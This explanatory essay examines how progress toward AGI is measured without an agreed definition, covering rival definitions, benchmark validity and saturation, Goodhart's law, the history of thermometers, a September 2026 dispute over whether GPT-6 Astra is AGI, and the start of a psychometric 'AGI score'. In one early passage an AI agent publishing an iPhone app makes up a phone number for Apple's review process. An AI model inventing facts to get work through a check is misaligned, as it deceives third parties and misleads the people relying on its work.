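# How to Measure Progress Toward AGI Without an Agreed Measure of Success

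## What it takes to measure something that has no agreed definition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad abilities at or above some human level. Definitions differ on how broad the abilities must be, what level they must reach and which humans to compare them with. The term is nearly thirty years old, but the field has no accepted test for whether a system qualifies. Laboratories raise money on the promise of building AGI, forecasters predict when it will arrive and some governments refer to it in their policies. People therefore measure progress toward it anyway, using question sets, games, samples of paid work and surveys of experts.

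### From a sorting program to general intelligence

Some tasks are easy to score, such as writing a program that sorts a list of names. An evaluator can run an AI system's program on two hundred test lists and mark each output right or wrong, and a second evaluator working independently will get the same score. This works because the goal is fixed, an answer key exists, the test lists are typical of the lists the program will be used on, and everyone agrees that a sorted list is the desired result.

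An ability is harder to measure without a fixed goal, an answer key, or a known set of tasks. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and the firm Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop with real customers and real money. "Run the shop" is not a fixed goal, because a shopkeeper could aim for this month's profit or for customers who come back next year. Research lacks both a fixed goal and an answer key. Nobody can compare a new hypothesis with the correct one, so somebody has to read and judge it, perhaps with a written rubric, or perhaps hand the job to another AI model. General ability also lacks a known set of tasks. An evaluator can test sorting on a sample of lists, but has no catalogue of "whatever people can do" to sample from.

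Finally, evaluators may not agree on what counts as a good result. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, but it made up a phone number for Apple's review process. An automatic check that the app is live would record a pass, though many employers would not consider the work acceptable.

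Kapoor and colleagues place evaluation methods on a gradient. It starts with single questions that have single answers, followed by open-ended chat, agent tasks scored only on the outcome, and agent tasks where someone also studies the log of what the agent did. It ends with "open-world" evaluations like the app, which use a few long, messy tasks in real settings. Tests further along the gradient are closer to the abilities people care about but harder to repeat. The app experiment cost about $1,000 and involved one task, which is enough to show that an agent can do such a thing but not to rank two models. AGI lies beyond even the open-world end, because it has none of the four supports.

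### Five definitions and what each would have one measure

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about the future of military technology. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle. Applying this definition requires two different measurements: the system's complexity and speed compared with the brain's, and the extent to which it can replace human intelligence in these operations.

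Shane Legg coined the phrase again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that he suggested it to Ben Goertzel as a book title. The book's definition includes "a reasonable degree of self-understanding" and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was made. A simpler definition spread among computer scientists, that of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. To test a machine against this definition, one would need a list of tasks and a sample of people, and the definition supplies neither. Goertzel acknowledges in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that the term has several related meanings and no precise one that is broadly accepted.

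OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". To apply this definition, an evaluator would use labor statistics to list occupations and weight them by value, then compare the system with the people who do them. This would leave out unpaid work. It is also unclear whether the system must actually be doing the work or only be able to, and law or custom can delay its use for years after it becomes capable. OpenAI has not used one definition consistently. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive restated the mission in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) without defining AGI.

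Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single threshold with a grid that rates performance on one axis and generality on the other. It counts only what a system can do, so it drops Gubrud's comparison with the brain. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, and "Exceptional" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A Competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks. Measuring that requires percentile data from skilled adults on a very large range of tasks, and the paper proposes no benchmark that would supply it.

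The fifth definition is based on learning rather than performance. The AI researcher François Chollet, whose formal definition accompanies his ARC-AGI tests, considers an AGI to be a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve problems it wasn't designed or trained to solve. A high score is therefore not enough, because the evaluator also has to know how much practice went into it. For a commercial model, that usually means knowing what was in the training data.

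*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies several families of AGI definition to one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed under a performance-based definition but failed under DeepMind's levels, a definition built on psychological ability tests, and Chollet's learning-based definition. The economic definition gave no verdict for lack of evidence on labor substitution. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, so the exact pattern should not carry much weight, but the verdicts differ because the definitions measure different things. Aguilera Briones describes DeepMind's levels, the psychological tests and Chollet's measure as "three quantities" rather than one.

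Forecasters also lack an agreed definition. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that expert surveys commonly ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which one version defines as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In survey results that Aguilera Briones cites, experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, but gave full automation of labor a 50% chance only by 2116. The two events sound almost the same, yet the dates are 69 years apart, so a forecast date means very little without the exact question.

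### The step at which two evaluators part company

Social scientists have measured disputed concepts such as democracy and ideology for decades. In their terms, a construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, and an operationalization is the choice of concrete tasks and scoring rules to stand in for it. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluating generative AI is the same kind of problem, and they adapt a framework from political science with four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to things one can observe. The instruments are the tasks, graders and scoring rules, and the measurements are the results they produce.

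Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, are deciding whether a model is AGI. Ana defines AGI as the ability to do economically valuable work, and Ben defines it as the ability to learn efficiently. The model does excellent bookkeeping after training on millions of ledgers. Ana counts this in its favor, but Ben gives it little weight because the model needed so much training data. More testing will not settle their disagreement, because they agree on every fact about the model and differ only on the definition.

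Even if Ben adopts Ana's definition, they can still measure it differently. GDPval, OpenAI's test of long professional tasks, was built for expert reviewers to grade by hand, yet people commonly report its results from GDPval-AA, a variant graded by a language model. Ana might use the experts and Ben the language model. If both use the experts, they can still give the model being tested different prompts, tools or numbers of attempts. And if they get the same score, they can still disagree about whether it is high enough. Morris and colleagues decline to say whether passing 90% of an AGI benchmark should be enough.

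Wallach and colleagues call the first sort of disagreement conceptual and disagreements over instruments operational. They complain that benchmark builders in machine learning tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument, without writing down a definition in between. Two well-known tests of mathematical reasoning, MATH and FrontierMath, illustrate the problem. MATH's description starts from problem-solving ability, and FrontierMath's from AI's potential contribution to mathematical research. Neither fully spells out its concept, so a reader who sees both under the heading "mathematical reasoning" may take them for an easy and a hard version of the same test. A separate written definition also lets people who cannot read the scoring code argue about what is being measured. In a public dispute such as the one in September 2026 over whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is AGI, finding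 the step where the sides begin to disagree comes before weighing anyone's scores.

### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if repeating the test or the grading gives consistent scores. AI systems give different answers on different runs, so some variation is normal, but much of the inconsistency comes from reporting. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. Where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Such overlaps are rare, since 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have results from only one party. Usually nobody can trace the cause of a difference, because 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run.

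A test can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit of agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. An idle agent would score 38% again on a rerun, but the test lacks construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects what it is supposed to measure. Evaluators look for several kinds of evidence of construct validity.

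A test has content validity if its tasks cover the whole construct, not only the part that is easy to test. Caban reports a study that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions onto the capabilities listed under the European Union's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to state falsehoods. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, the capabilities that bear on losing control of a system.

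A score has criterion validity if it tracks some outcome outside the test that people care about. Always guessing when unsure raises a model's score on multiple-choice medical exams, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that it does harm when a doctor relies on the model for a decision. Tests made for people are especially likely to lack criterion validity when given to models. A bar exam is informative about a human candidate because people who pass it can generally do many other things as well. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, a machine with the same score may not be able to do them.

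Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same thing. Many agent tests use a language model to play the customer, so versions of a test that use different models in that role should give similar results. In one experiment on retail tasks, which Caban also describes, changing that model moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The agent had not changed, so at least some of the simulated customers gave a poor measure of how well it serves real ones.

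Discriminant validity is the reverse requirement, that a score should not vary with things unrelated to the construct. Wallach and colleagues cite evidence that some measurements of mathematical reasoning rise and fall with how often particular numbers appear in a system's training data, even though the ability to add should not depend on how common the numbers are.

### Scales, and what happens to a test once people aim at it

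Even a valid score may not support the arithmetic people do with it. An ordinal scale gives only an order. DeepMind's levels are ordinal, with Expert above Competent and Competent above Emerging, but the scheme doesn't define those two steps as equal. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in score represent equal differences in the quantity measured. Judging whether progress is speeding up or slowing down means comparing differences, so it requires at least an interval scale.

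Equal differences in benchmark percentages seldom represent equal gains in ability. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 80% and 95%. Measured in points, progress has slowed, because the second gain (15) is half the first (30). Measured by error rate, it has sped up, because the first step divides mistakes by 2.5 and the second by 4. Both descriptions are true, and both rank the models in the same order. Choosing between them requires an argument about how much a point of score matters, which varies by task. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) quotes the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff's point that 80% accuracy might be good enough for sorting irises, but one would want 99% or more for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. An average of the two accuracies has no clear meaning.

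Tests also become less useful over time. One cause is saturation, when systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes them. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had passed human performance on the language benchmark SuperGLUE and called this a milestone toward general AI. Nobody now uses SuperGLUE to compare leading models. Kapoor and colleagues list five prominent benchmarks and test suites that had successors within two years. Another cause is contamination, when the test questions, or close paraphrases of them, appear in the training data. A model can then answer from memory questions that were meant to require reasoning. Keeping the questions private helps, but if they are made the same way as a public set, practice on that kind of question still raises scores.

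Practice of this kind is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Before anyone trains for a benchmark, having the ability is the main way to score well on it, so the score is a fair proxy. Once the score matters, developers look for the easiest way to raise it, which may not involve improving the ability. The sorting program's great advantage then becomes a weakness, and scores tend to stop being informative sooner on tasks that are easier to score, because a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on by trial and reward. Kapoor and colleagues note that Harbor, a leading evaluation platform, doubles as a training platform.

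### Thermometers before there was a theory of temperature

An experimenter in 1750 who wanted to know whether mercury expands evenly as it warms had to plot its volume against the true temperature, but to find the true temperature she needed a thermometer she already trusted. In *Scientific Representation* (2008), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argues that this circularity is general, because nobody can settle what counts as measuring a quantity and what the quantity is independently of each other. This does not prove that measurement has to wait for a definition.

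Hasok Chang's history *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how experimenters learned to measure temperature without an agreed definition of it. They started from touch, which puts things in a rough order of warmth. Next they used thermoscopes, which are tubes without a numbered scale in which a fluid rises and falls. These agreed with touch often enough that people came to place some trust in them, and then to trust them over touch when the two differed. (If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope gives one reading.) Experimenters then used the freezing and boiling points of water as fixed points, though establishing them was difficult because the boiling point varies with the pressure and the vessel. Marking equal degrees between these points made an ordinal scale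 look like an interval scale, but mercury and alcohol thermometers that matched at both points gave different readings between them.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to choose between thermometer fluids without a theory, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed, while air thermometers agreed much better. This tested the thermometers' reliability, but nobody could yet test their validity. Around the middle of the century, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out a theoretical definition of temperature, and air thermometer readings turned out to be close to it.

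The measurement of intelligence could develop as the measurement of temperature did, and something similar is already happening. Language models now pass some versions of Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text alone. Morris and colleagues conclude from this that the game is an insufficient test, not that AGI has arrived. They use a rough prior idea of intelligence to correct the test, as people could still use touch to correct the early thermoscope.

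Fixed points, such as the boiling point of water for thermometers, are harder to find for AGI. Human performance is the obvious candidate, but researchers at Google DeepMind have defined it in different ways. Morris and colleagues compare systems with adults who have the relevant skill, while Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system that writes better contracts than the median adult may write worse ones than the median lawyer. Unlike the boiling point of water, AI systems also change in response to the test, because developers train them on whatever it rewards.

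The deepest doubt about measuring general intelligence is whether it is one quantity. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that "There’s no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that abilities trade off against each other. The restlessness that helps young children learn fast and flexibly also makes them poor long-term planners. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that definitions of AGI differ partly because people want different things from AI, and no instrument will remove that difference. The history of thermometry offers a precedent for Gopnik's doubt. In the eighteenth century, careful measurement split the everyday notion of heat into temperature and quantity of heat. Refining AI tests seems more likely to lead to a similar split, into several quantities that can be measured reliably and no single one called intelligence,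 than to one measure of general intelligence.

### Sampling "everything"

Even a perfect test of each ability would not settle what counts as "general". Raji and colleagues take their paper's title from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms include a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors. Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks for "general" vision or language similarly claim to cover a whole field but contain an arbitrary selection. ImageNet, a set of labeled photographs, has classes ranging from particular dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". GLUE, a test of language understanding and the forerunner of SuperGLUE, was not based on a theory of language. Its makers informally surveyed colleagues, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them down partly for reasons such as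 licensing and awkward file formats. Raji and colleagues say that adding more tasks would not solve the problem, because any dataset is finite and made in a particular context. They deliberately limited their argument to vision and language, but it applies with more force to AGI, which is a broader claim.

Morris and colleagues accept that nobody can list every task a general intelligence could do. They propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Failing one task that people can typically do is enough to show that a system falls short. If the system keeps passing new tasks, any undiscovered failures eventually become too unusual to matter in practice.

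A finite sample can be informative about a much larger population, which is how opinion polls work. If a system passes 300 tasks drawn at random from some population, its failure rate across that population is probably below 1%, since a system that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about once in twenty tries. This inference depends entirely on random sampling, which requires something like a list to draw from. Pollsters have lists of voters or telephone numbers. An evaluator can get something similar for the support tickets a company received last year, or the bugs reported in a body of software, so the reply to Raji and colleagues succeeds in those cases. No such list exists for "everything people can do", so a clean record on the living benchmark is strong evidence only to the extent that independent people have tried hard to break it.

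## The September 2026 dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Within three days, two of the industry's best-known executives had suggested or said outright that AGI had arrived, but neither named a test that the model had passed.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing on the day of GPT-6 Astra's release with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, writes that he told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report from the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An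 Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said the model to "cross most people's AGI threshold" might be the one before Astra, Astra itself or the next one.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote more bluntly on X on September 6, "AGI has arrived." Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that he mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia processors OpenAI had used to train Astra and the 400,000 more on the way. It was his second such announcement of the year. In the first, he pointed to the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

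The Chinese commentator Wu (吴, 2026) points out in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When will AGI really have arrived?") that the two statements are different kinds of claim. "Astra is AGI" is a technical conclusion, and anyone who asserts it should give a definition and evidence. "We are in the AGI era" is a judgment about history that no test result could refute. Huang's statement is close to the first kind, but he gave no definition. He also profits from the belief that more computing power leads to AGI, which doesn't make him wrong but is a reason to look for evidence beyond his word.

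### The tests Astra had taken

On September 10 the AGI Society, which has a research conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Because neither executive had specified a test, the Society compared Astra's results with tests researchers have proposed over the past 75 years.

Some of the older tests are hard to run on a language model. Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the Robot Student Test, the machine enrolls at a university and earns a degree. In the Piaget-MacGyver Room, it has to solve problems using whatever objects are in the room. Nils Nilsson's Employment Test measures how many ordinary paid jobs a machine can do. The Society's list also includes Turing's imitation game, psychometric tests, and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something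 its designers cannot account for. The newer entries include the ARC-AGI puzzles, GAIA's tasks for AI assistants, measures of how long a task an agent can complete alone, and DeepMind's levels.

Astra had direct results on only part of this list. The nonprofit ARC Prize had tested it on ARC-AGI-3, where it scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness (the software around the model). ARC Prize did not call it AGI. The AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. Most of the other published results came from OpenAI and covered reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. None of those areas involves moving around a kitchen, as the Coffee Test requires, so the results don't show whether Astra could pass it. Whether that matters depends on whether "general" includes physical skill.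 DeepMind's levels, for example, leave it out.

Astra's scores varied widely across the tests it took. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems with checkable answers, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which Wu describes as closer to real office workflows. Wu concludes that Astra matches or beats people where the rules are clear and the answers can be checked, but still often fails where processes are long and goals are vague.

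The scores fit that conclusion but aren't enough to establish it. Each benchmark's makers chose how hard to make their tasks, and a score of 41.4% would be impressive if skilled office workers managed 30% and poor if they managed 95%. Without a human baseline for each test, we can't tell from the four scores how Astra compares with people, only that it passes some tests much more often than others. The scores also don't measure speed. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's release announcement, reports that Astra needed about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, while its predecessor needed about 75 and scored 65.7%. An employer might care more about saving half an hour per task than about the seven-point gain in score.

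The best evidence for Huang's side may be what people did with the model. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?") recounts an experiment by Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor with early access. Astra built him a walk-through version of the Library of Alexandria as it stood around 250 BC, with readable scrolls and several competing accounts of how the library was lost. The job combined programming, historical research, interaction design and storytelling, which normally belong to different occupations. Earlier models could do each part but could not assemble a finished product. However, nearly all the favorable examples came from people with early access or ties to OpenAI, who chose which projects to show.

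Around the same time, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proposed proof, which Astra then formalized and verified. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with the combined work of several. Of this work, only the formalization and verification can support a claim that Astra is AGI, though the internal model's part could support a claim that OpenAI has AGI.

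### One system, several verdicts

People who define AGI differently reach different verdicts from the same evidence. In a 2023 essay, Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that this reasoning treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. The first large language models were barely articulate but general, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. If AGI requires only generality, Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench doesn't disqualify it, since a general system can be mediocre.

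Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, looks at how a system acquired its abilities. He told Musser that a truly intelligent machine would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. A perfect score on every test above would not satisfy him if the model had been trained on most of the internet. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself. He thinks it still lacks a creative spark.

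It is unclear whether Astra meets OpenAI's charter definition, which requires outperforming people at most valuable work. Of the four tests, Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench are the closest to paid work, but a model could succeed on a sample of professional tasks and still not succeed in most jobs. In *Do we already have AGI?*, written some months before Astra, Todd suggests a stricter reading, under which one would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job, and finds that the models of the time clearly failed to meet it. Astra's scores are evidence of progress toward that standard, but they don't compare Astra with a hired person, as the standard requires.

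### Eight tasks out of ten

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, answered Huang by citing a bet he had made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They listed ten tasks and agreed that Brundage would win if AI could do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

Two of the tasks are to follow a new film and a new novel well enough to summarize them and answer questions about them. Four others are to write short biographies without inventing facts, write legal briefs without inventing cases, learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a layperson's description. Another is to translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. The last three are to write a Pulitzer-worthy book, write an Oscar-worthy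 screenplay, and make a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, all with little or no human help.

The test has two advantages over a bare announcement. First, Marcus and Brundage fixed it almost two years before Astra came out, and because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress, neither could set the standard purely to suit himself. Second, the tasks differ so much from one another that, according to the AGI Society, the two men regarded eight successes as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

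The threshold of eight tasks is higher than it looks because three of the ten require work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. A system that did the other seven would still need to produce one such work to pass, which very few people ever do. A system could therefore fail this test and still be AGI under any definition that uses the typical adult as its standard. Most of the tasks also need human judges, who can easily disagree about whether a screenplay is good enough for an Oscar. Astra's published results are relevant to a few of the tasks. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video game task, and Astra's work on the proposed Navier–Stokes proof resembles the translation task, though that task asks for arbitrary proofs rather than one.

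### When money depended on the word

For several years, the meaning of AGI had large financial consequences under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, the deal licensed only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. Huxiu attributes these terms to OpenAI's founding promise that AGI should benefit everyone. By this reasoning, investors could profit until OpenAI reached AGI, but after that the technology would be too important to be a company's private property.

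An early declaration of AGI would cut Microsoft off and free OpenAI, so Microsoft had reason to want a criterion that OpenAI's board could not meet just by voting. In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on one in 2023. Under that agreement, OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Neither company has published the contract, so this account of the criterion relies on press reports.

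Profit is an unusually reliable measure because it is easy to audit, but it has very little to do with general intelligence. A company could meet the criterion by earning $100 billion from a narrow product that a billion people use, and a system that could do any job would fail it if its owner gave the system away. The criterion made sense for deciding when investors had received enough.

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized and Microsoft took a stake of roughly 27%. The companies announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A declaration would also matter less than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if AGI came first. The panel's verdict would still affect other terms, including how long OpenAI had to share revenue. A panel can consider abilities that a profit figure misses, but unless the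 contract told its members which definition to use, they would have had to settle the disagreement between people like Agüera y Arcas and Bach. In April 2026, before the panel had to decide anything, the companies replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates. The license now runs to 2032 and the revenue share to 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares AGI.

Brockman's "spiritual concept" remark came about four months later. Huxiu does not infer from the timing that OpenAI felt free to speak of an AGI era because the term no longer had financial consequences. It reasons that companies change contracts for many commercial reasons and that Brockman may believe what he said. The sequence does show that two companies with excellent lawyers and access to the models tried a board decision, a profit figure and an expert panel before choosing fixed dates.

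### A vague word or several different ones

There are two explanations for why the argument over Astra was so hard to settle. One is that the term "AGI" is vague. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares it to giving "the Bay Area" as a driver's destination. That is good enough when the driver is a thousand miles away, but closer in, the driver has to know whether it means San Francisco, Oakland or San Jose, and the region's boundaries start to matter. On this view, people argue about AGI more than they used to because AI is getting close to it.

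The other explanation is that the term "AGI" is ambiguous, meaning that people use it for several different things. If so, they will sometimes disagree about which of two systems is closer to AGI, whereas if the term is merely vague, they should agree on that even when they disagree about whether either one qualifies.

Huxiu reports that three OpenAI leaders gave three different answers in the ten days or so around the release. Brockman thought the company had reached AGI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told Time that it hadn't quite, but that it would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said it was 80% of the way there. Their disagreement looks like vagueness about where AGI begins, since all three seem to have the same kind of progress in mind. Brockman and Altman differ by only months.

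Outside OpenAI, people disagree about what to measure as well as where to set the threshold. Imagine two successors to Astra. One can do twice as many paid jobs but needs ten times as much training data. The other can do no more jobs than Astra but learned everything it knows from a small library. Someone who follows OpenAI's charter would say the first is closer to AGI, and Bach would presumably choose the second. A more precise threshold would not reconcile them, because they disagree about whether to measure economic work or learning efficiency. Agüera y Arcas holds a third position, that the field reached AGI years ago.

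Irving's comparison allows for some of this. San Francisco and San Jose are different places, but the difference hardly matters from a thousand miles away. The comparison works as long as the differences between people's definitions of AGI are small relative to the progress still needed. The 69-year gap between the two expert forecasts in the previous section suggests that some of these differences are not small. Vagueness seems to explain the dispute among people who share a definition, and ambiguity explains most of the rest.

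Vagueness and ambiguity also need different remedies. People can settle a vague border by choosing a cutoff, such as a score of eight out of ten, and accepting that it is slightly arbitrary. When a word is ambiguous, the speaker has to say which meaning is intended. In the Stratechery interview, the host suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after training. Brockman replied that as long as a system adapts to its user, whether it stores what it learns in the model itself or in written notes is a detail. That exchange was more productive than most of the September dispute because both men said what they were talking about.

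### Whether to drop the term

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper that the field would be better off without AGI as a goal. They warn of an "illusion of consensus", where a shared word makes people think they share an aim. They also describe a "generality debt", in which researchers who promise a general system put off deciding what it should be good at, whom it should serve and what drawbacks are acceptable. They want researchers to state more specific goals, pursue several of them and give more people a say in choosing them.

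In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton contrast AGI with nuclear weapons. A bomb visibly explodes or it doesn't, and the first one changed military strategy at once. They expect no such moment for AGI, because a technology's economic effects depend on how fast people and organizations adopt it, which can take decades. A company's announcement that it has AGI therefore wouldn't help businesses and governments decide what to do next.

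The Astra release supports them on this last point. OpenAI delayed the model and restricted access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities because it had reached a threshold in the company's safety policy, not because anyone thought it was AGI. Fried reports that Astra was the first model to reach this "critical" cybersecurity threshold, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The threshold is narrow enough to test for, and OpenAI had decided beforehand that reaching it would have consequences.

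Todd also prefers precise terms but defends the idea behind AGI. He argues that an AI with gaps in its abilities remains a tool that makes people more productive, while one that can do almost everything a person can is more like an addition to the workforce, or even a new species. Such a system could also take over scientific research, including research on AI, which might speed up growth in a way that electricity and the internet never did. Todd also worries about announcing AGI too early. If people hear that it has arrived and see that life goes on much as before, they may stop taking warnings about actual AGI seriously.

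This is a good argument for paying attention to breadth. A system that can do 95% of a job still needs a person to do the rest, and that person may set the pace of the whole job, so the last few abilities could matter more than all the progress before them. But it is a better argument for the replacement terms Todd lists than for the word "AGI". One of them, which Todd concedes is a lot less catchy, is the "Automated Coder", defined by the forecasting group AI Futures Project as an AI that could replace a leading AI project's entire software engineering staff. People who disagree about the nature of intelligence could still agree on whether such a project needs its engineers.

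## Scoring AI against a list of human mental abilities

In the September dispute there was no agreed test of general ability, and most of the scores people quoted had no human baseline. Psychologists have long experience with both problems. For more than a century they have tested people's memory, vocabulary, reasoning and speed, and used the results to work out which abilities go together. Researchers led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, have used this work to build an "AGI score" from 0% to 100%. Google DeepMind has instead proposed a chart of ten separate scores, each showing where a system would rank among people.

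### Where the list of abilities comes from

Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, reported in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Later researchers found the same pattern across almost every kind of mental test and named it the positive manifold. Some of the correlations are stronger than others. For example, people's vocabulary scores correlate strongly with their general knowledge, but only weakly with how fast they can cross out every letter "e" on a page. Researchers use a statistical method called factor analysis to infer from these differences a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that would produce all the correlations. Vocabulary and general knowledge would share one factor, and crossing out letters would belong to another.

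The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines the results of decades of such analyses. Raymond Cattell distinguished the ability to solve unfamiliar problems from the knowledge a person has built up. His student John Horn added further broad abilities, and John Carroll reanalyzed more than 460 sets of test results for a 1993 book. The combined theory has three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction and spatial scanning. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing. The top layer is *g*, a general factor for whatever all the tests have in common. Horn never accepted *g*, but psychologists can use the two lower layers without settling that argument. Most major intelligence tests now follow the CHC layout.

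### Ten domains, ten points each

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The 33 authors include Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who did much to combine earlier theories of intelligence into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Their score covers ten domains taken from the theory's broad abilities. Each domain is worth 10% of the total, divided among narrower abilities. A system that passes everything scores 100% and counts as AGI.

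| Domain | One of the tasks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
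| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
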